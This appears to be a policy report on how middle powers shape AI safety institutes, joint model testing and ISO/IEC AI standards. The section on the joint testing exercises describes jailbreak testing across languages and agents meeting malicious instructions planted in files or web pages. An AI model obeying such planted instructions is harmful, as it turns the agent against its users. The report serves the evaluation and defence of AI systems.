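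Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the institute. Munich has technology companies and a research community, Berlin has the ministries, Darmstadt has engineering and cybersecurity expertise, and Saarbrücken has a well-known cluster of AI and computer science research. The choice is partly about whether to put the institute near the people who would use its findings or those who could produce them.

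Wählisch considers all this less important than what happens when the institute's researchers find a serious danger. The government has yet to decide which authority could demand corrective action, when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must step in, and when the public should be told. He warns that without a set procedure for acting on evaluations, DE-AISI could produce impressive research that has no effect.

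Germany's case will eventually allow a before-and-after comparison. The country already had a large economy, strong research centres and a well-organised standards system before June 2026, so if German methods later begin to appear in the Network's tests and guidance, the institute will be a more plausible explanation than those existing strengths. After only six months, there is not yet a record to judge.

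### Changes of name, mission and government

A government can change a safety institute's purpose while keeping its staff. The US AI Safety Institute began as part of NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight in its mission to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. The centre still does technical work, including an initiative on standards for AI agents launched in early 2026, and the US is still in the Network. But the US had launched the Network, and partners who had planned joint work with a safety institute now had to work with a body that was also meant to help American companies compete.

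The British institute had changed its name four months earlier, in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kore and Dhawan record that the institute's website replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected that the new remit had explicitly cut out any attention to bias.

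The British change did not follow directly from an election. A Conservative government had founded the institute, and the Labour government that renamed it had been in office for seven months. Labour later increased its funding. The critics were right that the remit had become narrower, but the institute continued to study the safety of advanced AI in general, which is the part of its work that matters most to the Network. In November 2026 it concluded that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

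The November warning also shows the access an institute gains from being close to government. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027. An outside professor with the same evidence would probably not have got a meeting. It is not yet known whether the institute's evidence will change the wording of any G20 text.

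The institute's closeness to government reduces its independence. It is a directorate of the ministry, with no separate legal existence. In September 2026, its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both roles can help her bring technical findings into policy quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell scientific advice from the government's own position.

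A more separate status would help only up to a point, because the government can reverse it. In November 2025, DSIT turned Building Digital UK, an executive agency with its own management, into a directorate, and it planned to do the same with the UK Space Agency in April 2026. Wählisch recommends stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The freedom to publish probably matters most abroad, because foreign evaluators can check a published method even if they distrust the government that paid for it.

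### What a readiness index can measure

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), released in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, comes close to providing a single international score for capacity, which would be useful because institutes differ so much. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

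The researchers examined 24 countries, including every country in the table above except Kenya. They asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute or a public budget for AI governance. The answers feed into 22 indicators, and each country is rated S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each indicator. A country receives the highest tier whose conditions it meets in full. To reach tier A for incident reporting, for example, it needs an official channel for reports, a legal duty to report and a published record of a case that officials handled. Only six of the 24 countries reached A or S.

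The 22 indicators belong to six groups, and the researchers treat tiers S and A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements":

| Group of indicators | Share of ratings in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
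| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Countries have thus found it easier to create offices than to do the technical work. Sixteen of the 24 had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only 11 had them for safety research and only five for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The gap is similar in international work, where 14 countries did well at taking part in international bodies and joint evaluations, but only seven did well at warning one another about risks and holding joint exercises.

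High-income countries were better prepared overall, which fits the view that capacity depends partly on wealth. However, the upper-middle-income countries did no better overall than the poorest group, although this comparison is weak because that group consists of only Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

The index measures how complete a country's whole system is, so a country with one excellent safety institute and little else can look unprepared. On the indicator for coordination and specialised bodies, a country with a coordinating office, an AI regulator and some published guidance gets an A even if it has no institute, while a country with only an institute gets a C. An institute can raise a country's tier for safety research, but so can a research programme without an institute.

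It also doesn't measure size or quality. On the yes-or-no question about public funding, £1 million counts the same as £100 million. None of the 130 questions covers how many people an institute employs or how much computing power it has. One covers whether a country has arrangements for reviewing systems before release, but not whether developers hand over their models. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so Germany gets credit for rules that it wrote jointly with 26 other states. The evidence ends on 31 August 2026, the day Germany formally announced DE-AISI. On the question of whether an institute exists, a core of borrowed officials could count for as much as the British institute.

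The researchers worked from public documents and recorded a "no" when they found no evidence, so countries that publish little probably score too low. They published no total scores or rankings and warned against treating the assessment as a judgement on any country's governance capacity.

Even a perfect index would be hard to use to explain influence. One of its indicators counts belonging to the Network, being a participating member of SC 42, signing joint statements and hosting conferences. The composite score by Schwab and colleagues also includes participation in international AI governance. Using either index to explain why some countries take part more than others would therefore compare participation partly with itself. Using only the indicators for funding, research and testing would be safer.

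## Who designs the tests that the safety institutes run together?

The Network has run three joint testing exercises and published its first guidance. The records show which members led this work, which supplied the test material and whose methods ended up in the shared text.

### How the Network is organised

According to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), the ten members that first met in San Francisco were nearly the same as the governments that had agreed in Seoul to link their institutes, except that Kenya had joined and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. The Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Adan and colleagues saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. The meeting's announcement called the ten the "initial" members, but the membership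 was still the same in July 2026.

At first, the British and American institutes did most of the secretarial work. The UK became coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government presented the Network's new name as part of a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. The change also suited the American member, which had already dropped "safety" from its own name.

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Core members, with an established institute or an equivalent, would vote, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources. Countries at an early stage of AI safety work could join working groups as associates, without a vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could contribute to particular projects as observers. Tiers would let the Network admit more countries without giving all of them sensitive material or slowing the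 technical work. They might also allow China to take part, since its government or research centres could join below the core tier even if the US opposed full membership.

Adan and colleagues accept that formal ranks could disappoint countries that expected a higher one. A more serious drawback for middle powers is that they would need a well-resourced institute to get a vote. Kenya now has the same formal status as the UK, but under this scheme it might become an associate.

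*Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, compares three ways to run a permanent secretariat. If members took turns running it, as in the G7, no country would dominate, but priorities could shift and knowledge could be lost at each handover. A secretariat fixed in one country would be more stable, but other members might suspect the host of putting its own interests first. An intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD could offer legitimacy, shared funding and links to countries without institutes, but it might react slowly to new risks, and companies could find it harder to give it access to their models.

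Adan and colleagues preferred a small secretariat with permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three temporary places for others. The American institute's later change of mission is an argument against permanent places, because a new government could have redirected part of the secretariat. The current arrangement is closest to a secretariat fixed in one country. However, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the UK as coordinator "in 2026", which leaves room for rotation. (AISI is the usual abbreviation for an AI safety or security institute.)

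### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether institutes get the same results | Safeguards in different languages | AI agents |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the strand on fraud and data leaks |
| Lead | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for cybersecurity |

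Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the November 2024 exercise. American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, but the model's scores differed by more than five percentage points between teams. The teams compared code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer from the text. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

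On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The American team, which had put the most work into its prompts, got the highest score. That team also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. When members discussed the results, they saw that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

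*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members took up this problem in the February 2025 exercise, for which they translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Overall, the results for every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those for English. Results were weakest for jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili), at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

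Another AI model graded the same answers, to test whether it could replace human graders. Its grades differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the AI grader accepted because of the warning. Members also found faults in the prompts. The Canadian team, which was responsible for Cantonese, pointed out that one prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

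In July 2025 the Network moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages that tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Even the best results for a particular model and type of risk were about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the February exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects had changed.

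The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They repeated public hacking tests with different settings to see which settings affected the results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could use on a task produced almost no additional successes. Agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they can do.

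### Who did the work

Singapore is the only member that every account names as a leader of all three exercises. Accounts differ on some of the other leaders. Vij and colleagues name only Singapore as leader of the February exercise, but the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) adds Japan and the UK. A second Australian page also lists Japan among the leaders of the July exercise. The US helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either of the larger exercises that followed.

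The reports on those two exercises list 46 and 70 contributors. They don't give a country for each person, but the names appear in what look like national groups, which makes an estimate possible:

| Member | Contributors, February 2025 | Contributors, July 2025 | People named in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Australia | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| South Korea | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| UK | 4 | 11 | 0 |
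| Canada | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| France | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Kenya | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Japan | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| EU | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| US | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya and South Korea kept their whole teams, and Singapore kept most of its team. The UK replaced everyone, probably because it had moved from languages to cybersecurity. The two exercises were only five months apart, so this is weak evidence of whether the teams will last for years.

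Australia had the largest group in July 2025, four months before its government announced a safety institute. The group drew on the public research agency CSIRO, the University of New South Wales and three smaller organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). So a country can contribute a great deal without a safety institute if a ministry can bring in researchers from elsewhere. Leading an exercise this way may be harder, since every member that led one had an institute.

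Leading the joint tests gave Singapore considerable control over the method. Its team ran most of the tests on fraud, data leaks and languages, wrote the instructions for human graders and supplied the tool that calculated their results. Other members could still change the design. After the February exercise, they objected that human graders could see the AI grader's verdict before judging for themselves, so Singapore separated the human and AI grading in July. France tried a different prompt for the AI grader because the original asked it to identify the type of risk, which the testers already knew. South Korea tested whether the randomness of a model's answers affected its safety and found no significant difference.

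### From national tools to shared guidance

The Network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), covers tests in which software grades a model's answers. The full text carries the Network's new initials and lists no individual authors. The UK, as coordinator, had said it would lead the drafting.

In the pilot, the three teams used two testing programs, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. Singapore then used Moonshot for the language and fraud tests. The guidance now recommends such software because shared tools reduce coding errors and make results easier to repeat, and it gives both programs as examples. This is a modest success for Singapore. But there is little evidence that other institutes have adopted Moonshot, since in the joint exercises they mostly graded answers that Singapore had already produced with it.

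Other parts of the guidance come from national documents. The guidance advises evaluators to consider the purpose of a test, and refers them to Singapore's Starter Kit for testing AI applications. A company using AI in hiring, for example, may care more about missing good candidates than about letting weak ones through. The guidance also takes advice from a British document on dividing test questions into separate sets, so that evaluators don't adjust their prompts on the questions they later use for the final score. It uses the British institute's term "capability elicitation" for what the US calls "performance optimisation".

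The guidance draws most on American work. Its main text refers ten times to NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on automated testing that the guidance builds on. It refers seven times to British papers, including twice to one written jointly with the Americans, and three times to Singapore's Starter Kit. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) had already said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of the American centre's own work. It also said that the centre took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

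The US thus had the clearest influence on the guidance, even though it was not a listed participant in the two larger exercises. A good draft at the right time influenced the guidance more than months of shared testing did. This fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that early involvement matters, although the US also benefited from founding the Network and hosting the San Diego meeting.

The work on languages had much less influence. In February 2026, the members agreed on eight principles, including that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. This was the main lesson of the exercises that Singapore had led, but the July guidance contains no recommendation on it, though later guidance may. According to UK AISI, the members plan to work on agents next. That work will be a better test of whether the 2025 exercises shape the Network's rules.

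Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper alongside the guidance on one of five questions that members had left open in February. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, lists a fourth paper, by the EU's AI Office. The Canadian paper argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can, including how uncertain their results are. For example, if a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, its likely score on similar questions ranges from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may not be better.

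France advises starting with the decision a test is meant to inform. Singapore AISI adapted its paper, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from the national Starter Kit. These papers give their countries an early draft on questions that members have yet to settle, though they don't have the standing of agreed guidance. The American draft had earlier given the United States the same advantage.

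### What Singapore and Kenya gain

Singapore's record suggests that a small state can lead technical work among much larger countries if it brings something they can use immediately. Singapore had testing software, a team that stayed with the project and a willingness to do laborious jobs such as preparing spreadsheets for graders in nine or ten languages. It also had practical experience outside the Network. By May 2025, a Singaporean pilot programme had paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers, according to the AI Verify Foundation, which runs the programme with Singapore's media and technology regulator.

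Wealth and English may have helped Singapore, but they can't fully explain its role. Canada is also rich and works in English, and Japan founded its institute three months before Singapore did, yet neither played as large a part. Singapore's institute was about six months old at the time of the pilot, so its early standing probably came more from tools and experience elsewhere in the government. A country that set up a new office without such resources might not do as well.

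Singapore has also worked with partners outside the full Network's joint tests. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how Singapore and South Korea tested agents together in settings such as customer service, without needing the US or the UK to organise the work.

Kenya has much less to invest, and it has led no exercise and written none of the accompanying papers. Its clearest contribution is ten new fraud tasks that its team wrote on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, which members used in every language. These made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks, and the rest came from public collections. This counts as influence because it changed the contents of a joint test. Kenyan experts also translated and graded the Kiswahili material and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results.

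In return, Kenya learns how well safeguards work in a language that developers may neglect. In February 2025, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. Seah and colleagues later found that AI graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan regulator could cite that finding to insist on human graders. But the published results don't show which model did better, so they are little help to a Kenyan company choosing between the two models.

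Membership doesn't give Kenya early access to frontier models either. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models through the Network, because some members might not be able to protect such sensitive information and the companies would probably prefer to deal with governments one at a time. The models named in the first two exercises were already public. Kenya can therefore help decide how institutes test models without being able to test the most important ones before release.

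### What voluntary guidance can change

A sceptic could say that the exercises and the guidance matter little because they are technical notes that nobody has to follow. The guidance is also narrower than its title suggests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and studies of human uplift, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know how much a model would help a novice carry out an attack.

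Technical advice can still change what institutes do, even though it has no legal force. Although no rule required it, Singapore's team corrected its mathematics score in 2024 because two other teams had got a different result and the logs showed why. Institutes that want others to trust their findings have a reason to use methods that others accept, and a government with few evaluators may find it easier to adopt shared guidance than to write its own.

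Binding law could add to this effect. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply, according to the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter. It calls for evaluations that measure what they are supposed to, apply to real conditions and give repeatable results. The Network's guidance sets out practical steps towards all three.

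The EU's AI Office belongs to the Network and also enforces the Act, so its officials could treat the guidance as a sign of good practice when they review a company's tests. That would give Singapore's examples and Britain's methods some influence in the EU market, where neither country makes the law. The code predates the guidance by a year, so it cannot have relied on it. The guidance is only five months old, and it is too early to know whether the AI Office will use it.

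## How do countries shape AI standards, and what do the participation figures show?

The Network's first guidance had to satisfy ten members, whereas an international AI standard has to pass through SC 42, which had 75 national standards bodies as members in 2025. The work often takes three years or more. It can be worthwhile because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally expect governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. The ISO/IEC rulebook, known as the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), refers to this "special status" and to the WTO's six principles for such standards, which include openness, consensus and a "development dimension".

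### From proposal to published standard

Each country votes through its national standards body, which has one vote and usually decides how to use it after consulting a mirror committee, a group of domestic experts who follow the international committee's work. The body also nominates experts to SC 42's working groups, where they write the drafts. These experts serve in a personal capacity, so they can support a clause that their own country later votes against. Their employers usually pay them, since ISO and IEC don't, which is one reason so many of them are company staff.

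A project often starts as a preliminary work item, while a few people find out whether a standard is needed. This stage requires little more than an idea and someone with time to develop it. In April 2024, for example, SC 42 registered two Indian items, one on the reliability of AI systems and one on removing identifying details from training data (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Under rules that took effect on 5 October 2026, a preliminary item lapses if it doesn't become a formal proposal within 24 months (ISO, 2026).

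A formal proposal needs a completed form, an outline of the text and, in SC 42's practice, a nominated editor. Participating members then vote on it. Under the long-standing rule, two-thirds of those voting yes or no must be in favour, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five members must promise experts to do the work. The new Directives probably keep these thresholds, since none of the twenty main changes ISO announced concerns them.

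SC 42 first decides at a plenary, its twice-yearly full meeting, whether to hold the ballot. In October 2024 it considered six new proposals, with three nominated editors from India and one each from China, Japan and South Korea. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the US and the UK each objected to four of the six, but all six went to a ballot. The most disputed was an Indian-led proposal on the quality of data that generative AI produces. Australia, Germany, the UK and the US objected, and four other countries abstained. Four votes against can defeat a proposal at the ballot only if fewer than twelve countries vote yes or no. By September 2025, the subject was among the new areas in SC 42's work programme.

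The requirement for experts can be harder to meet than the vote, because other countries must provide labour as well as approval. South Korea's project on "lightweight" AI, meaning systems that can run on limited computing power, shows how long meeting this requirement can take. The project began as a preliminary item in April 2023. A year later it needed a second ballot, to which the US objected, and India nominated two experts from companies. In October 2024 SC 42 clarified the scope to exclude efficient training, which another project now covers. The Korean project was still active a year later.

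Once members approve a proposal, a working group writes the text. The editor collects comments, proposes changes and produces new drafts. A country can influence the wording with the least effort at this stage, if it has someone to read the drafts and join the calls. Doing this for every project in a committee is demanding. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, and it lists "call fatigue" among its challenges.

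After the working group finishes, national bodies comment on a committee draft, and the draft's editor and experts review the comments. If a point has not come up in the meeting and needs a national answer, SC 42 asks that countries get at least four weeks to reply. This helps small standards bodies, which may need time to reach the only person in their country who understands the question.

The enquiry stage is the main vote, and national bodies outside SC 42 can take part. To pass, a draft needs approval from at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote yes or no, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Suppose 28 participating members vote in favour and 12 against. The draft meets the first requirement with 70% approval. But if ten other national bodies also vote, two of them against, then 14 of the 50 votes are negative, or 28%, and the draft fails.

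However, a negative vote counts only if the member gives technical reasons for it. If three of the twelve participating members that voted no gave none, their votes are excluded. That leaves 11 negative votes out of 47, or 23%, and the draft passes. A country that can't find an engineer to write down its objection may therefore lose its vote against the text. The voting rules also limit the largest powers, because the US and China have one vote each, and with 40 participating members voting, it takes 14 to block a draft on the first test.

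If the draft changes technically after the enquiry, members vote again on a final version, with the same thresholds. ISO and IEC then publish it. ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, took 38 months from SC 42's approval of the project in October 2020 to publication in December 2023. An Indian-led project on checking whether AI systems work as intended has taken longer. SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on it in April 2022 and later moved the target for publication to July 2026.

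The new Directives give projects 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to a year for a full standard, and cancel those that run late. A country with few experts may welcome a shorter commitment, but it will also have less time to react, since the committee can shorten the ballot on a proposal from twelve weeks to eight. From May 2027, committees must also track the date by which they decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw each published standard, so a country that wants to protect a clause has to keep following the subject after publication.

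### Who joins, who leads and who attends

An ISO page archived in December 2020 showed that SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members. By September 2025 it had 49 and 26, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Total membership had risen by 60% in less than five years, including about 15% in the last year. About a third of the members were developing countries.

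Membership requires far fewer resources from a country than leadership does. The table counts the convenors SC 42 appoints to its own working groups and to those it shares with other committees. It also counts the project editors SC 42 reappointed in October 2020 and October 2024, so it omits some editors, especially those with new projects.

| Country | Convenors, September 2025 | Editor posts renewed, 2020 | Editor posts renewed, 2024 |
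|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ireland | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| US | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 27 |

Middle powers hold most of the convenor and editor posts. In the latest figures, the US and China together had two of the eleven convenors and four of the 27 editors. The US also provides the committee manager and the chair, whose term ISO lists as running until the end of 2027. The secretariat, ANSI, proposes the chair, and the new Directives encourage it to consider candidates from other countries.

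The middle powers in these posts are mostly rich. OECD members held ten of the eleven convenor posts and 23 of the 27 editor posts, which fits Büthe and Mattli's observation about ISO and IEC in general. South Africa and Uganda are exceptions. South Africa provides a convenor for the joint group on language processing, but the table doesn't count this post because South Africa fills it on behalf of ISO's language committee. In April 2024 SC 42 appointed a Ugandan editor for a technical report on how people and machines work together. Technical reports give information but set no requirements.

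Ireland's three convenors are the most surprising figure, since the country has about five million people and belongs to the Network only through the EU. Ireland provided the leader and the secretary of one of the three study groups that prepared SC 42's first programme, and that leader now runs the working group on trustworthiness. In 2025 Ireland also took over the group on foundational standards, which a Canadian had led from the start. A small country can evidently win these posts without a safety institute.

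Several countries have kept a post when the person in it left. Lists from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, show that China's present convenor was previously secretary of the same working group. In 2025, the secretary of Japan's group also became its convenor, and another Japanese expert took over as secretary. A secretary learns the procedures and meets the members, so a standards body that fills both posts has a successor ready. Countries do not keep these posts automatically, as Canada's loss of its group shows.

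The new procedure for choosing convenors favours countries that plan ahead. According to JISC/JSA (2026), a bilingual Japanese edition, the committee must invite candidates for at least six weeks when a term ends. If more than one candidate stands, the one with the most votes wins. A national body will probably be too late if it waits for the call before looking for a willing expert and an employer to pay for the expert's time.

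Individual editors also stay for a long time. Nine people held the eleven editor posts that SC 42 renewed in 2020. SC 42 reappointed five of them in 2024 and supported two others from the group as editors of new projects. A country's total can therefore depend on very few people. In 2024, one person held both American editor posts, and another held two of the four British posts. If the American editor had retired, the US total would have fallen to zero, even with no change at ANSI.

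Attendance figures are less consistent. The business plan gives about 250 people at each plenary, half of them online, out of more than 800 experts in the committee. But Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reported more than 350 experts from 70 countries at the New Delhi plenary in 2025. Seventy is close to SC 42's total membership at the time, so the report may have counted all member countries instead of only those that attended. The organisers of the April 2026 plenary in Singapore expected over 250 experts from more than 35 countries.

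The parent committee's attendance record lists 25 participating members and one observer, Peru, at its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Of the Network's ten members, eight were among the 25, the European Commission attended as a partner organisation, and Kenya was absent. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries there. Zimbabwe had participated and Tanzania had observed six months earlier, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025), but neither attended in São Paulo. Countries that miss meetings are poorly placed to follow a draft that takes three years.

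### Who India's experts are

India's records show in more detail what membership means in practice. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), a state body, represents the country in ISO. BIS's October 2024 *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* contains 86 registrations for 41 people, many of whom had joined several groups. BIS had asked experts whether they were still contributing, and marked 33 of the registrations "No further response".

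| Affiliation | People | Marked as not responding in every group they had joined |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 14 | 5 |
| Universities and colleges | 5 | 1 |
| State bodies | 5 | 4 |
| None given | 5 | 0 |
| Personal capacity | 4 | 2 |
| Wadhwani AI, a non-profit organisation | 4 | 4 |
| NASSCOM, an industry association | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 19 |

Almost half of the people on the list had stopped responding. That left 22 people, so the full list makes India's delegation look almost twice as large as it was, and a count of registrations would exaggerate its size even more. Most of the five people with no affiliation had registered recently, so BIS had not yet had much reason to ask about their work. Under the Directives, all working-group experts serve in a "personal capacity", but in this table BIS used that label only for people who weren't there on behalf of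 an employer.

Four of the five experts from state bodies had not responded, compared with five of the 14 from private companies. The one state expert who had responded was an official from BIS itself. These are small numbers, and people at a railway IT centre or an agricultural research council may have had more urgent work. Still, the figures suggest that registering experts achieves little unless a government also gives its experts time for standards work.

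In its August list, BIS marked 35 of 78 registrations as not responding and noted that India needed to find experts for the group on functional safety, which deals with AI in systems where a failure could injure someone. By October, three more people had joined that group. BIS also proposed removing experts who didn't reply by a deadline in August, but they were still on the October list. Keeping inactive experts makes a delegation look larger than it is, but if BIS removes them too quickly, India could lose someone who was only busy for a few months.

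In October 2024, SC 42 reappointed two Indian editors and supported three more for new projects. The five project leaders, none of them officials, were a professor, three company employees (from Intel, ABB and Infosys) and one person taking part in a personal capacity. That person was registered in six groups, more than anyone else. The BIS official was registered in several of the same groups and helped develop one of the proposals. India's record thus depended on a few committed individuals, with a state agency nominating them and tracking the work.

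A national expert may work for a foreign company. Six of the 14 company employees worked for Tata Consultancy Services and two for Infosys, both Indian firms. The other six worked for Indian offices or members of international groups, including Samsung, Intel and ABB. These experts may know Indian conditions well and still share the priorities of a head office in Seoul or California. A multinational can also have employees in several delegations at once. The voting rules limit company influence to some extent, because companies have no vote and BIS decides India's position, but much of the wording is settled before the vote.

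For a middle power with a small public research budget, company staff may be the only way to cover so many projects. Excluding them would leave more of the drafting to countries that include them. A mirror committee can correct for some of the bias by including members from universities, consumer groups and government, if those members have time to read the drafts. In May 2026, the foundational standards working group of India's mirror committee had such a mix. BIS's *LITD 30 : WG01-Foundation standards Working Group* lists an academic as convenor and ABB, BIS and a college among the members. Five of the first six people listed were also on the October 2024 list, so at least this part of India's effort had continued.

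### Europe's own committee

The EU has a second route into AI standards through JTC 21, the joint AI committee of its two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 writes standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted such a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Only European national standards bodies can vote in JTC 21, including the British one, which remained a member after Brexit. India, Japan and Canada have no vote on texts that their companies may have to follow to sell in the EU.

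Countries outside Europe can influence European standards indirectly, because SC 42 and JTC 21 share some of their work. The two committees and an IEC committee planned a joint ballot on the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which covers functional safety, so a Japanese comment on that text could also change the European version. SC 42's business plan reports cooperation on "a considerable number of projects", but also lists using the formal agreements between the international and European organisations as one of the committee's challenges.

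This gives countries outside Europe a reason to watch how the two committees divide the work. In 2022 SC 42 set up a small group to consider which European projects the two could develop together. Two years later BIS recorded that no Indian expert had joined it, although India had 41 experts on its list. The group was one of the few places where India could have learned early which European texts might become international ones.

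China led the work on ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard that describes how to manage the quality of data for machine learning. According to the Chinese news report *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), an official of the Chinese institute for electronics standards said that EU bodies have adopted it as an important technical reference for checking whether AI systems comply with rules. If the claim is right, it is a good example of how work in SC 42 can affect another jurisdiction's rules. But the official had an interest in the standard's success, and the report doesn't name the EU bodies or any document in which they use the standard.

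### When a post leads to a changed text

China's apparent role in AI standards depends heavily on what one counts. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports 29 basic standards and 49 for particular industries, such as smart cities and manufacturing. China's market regulator coordinated companies, research institutions and 15 technical bodies to produce them. In SC 42, however, China had one convenor and two of the 27 reappointed editors. These figures are compatible because the 78 include work in other committees and projects still under way, and "leading" a standard might mean proposing it, editing it or doing either jointly with others. Such a national total is therefore best read as a measure of effort.

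Posts are also an imperfect guide to who changed a text, because editors write down what the whole group agrees. ISO/IEC 5259-4 belongs to a data-quality series whose other parts have had editors from Japan, South Korea and the US, and each part had to fit with the rest. A count by editor would credit each part to one country, although experts from all four editors' countries, and from others, may have shaped the terms the parts share.

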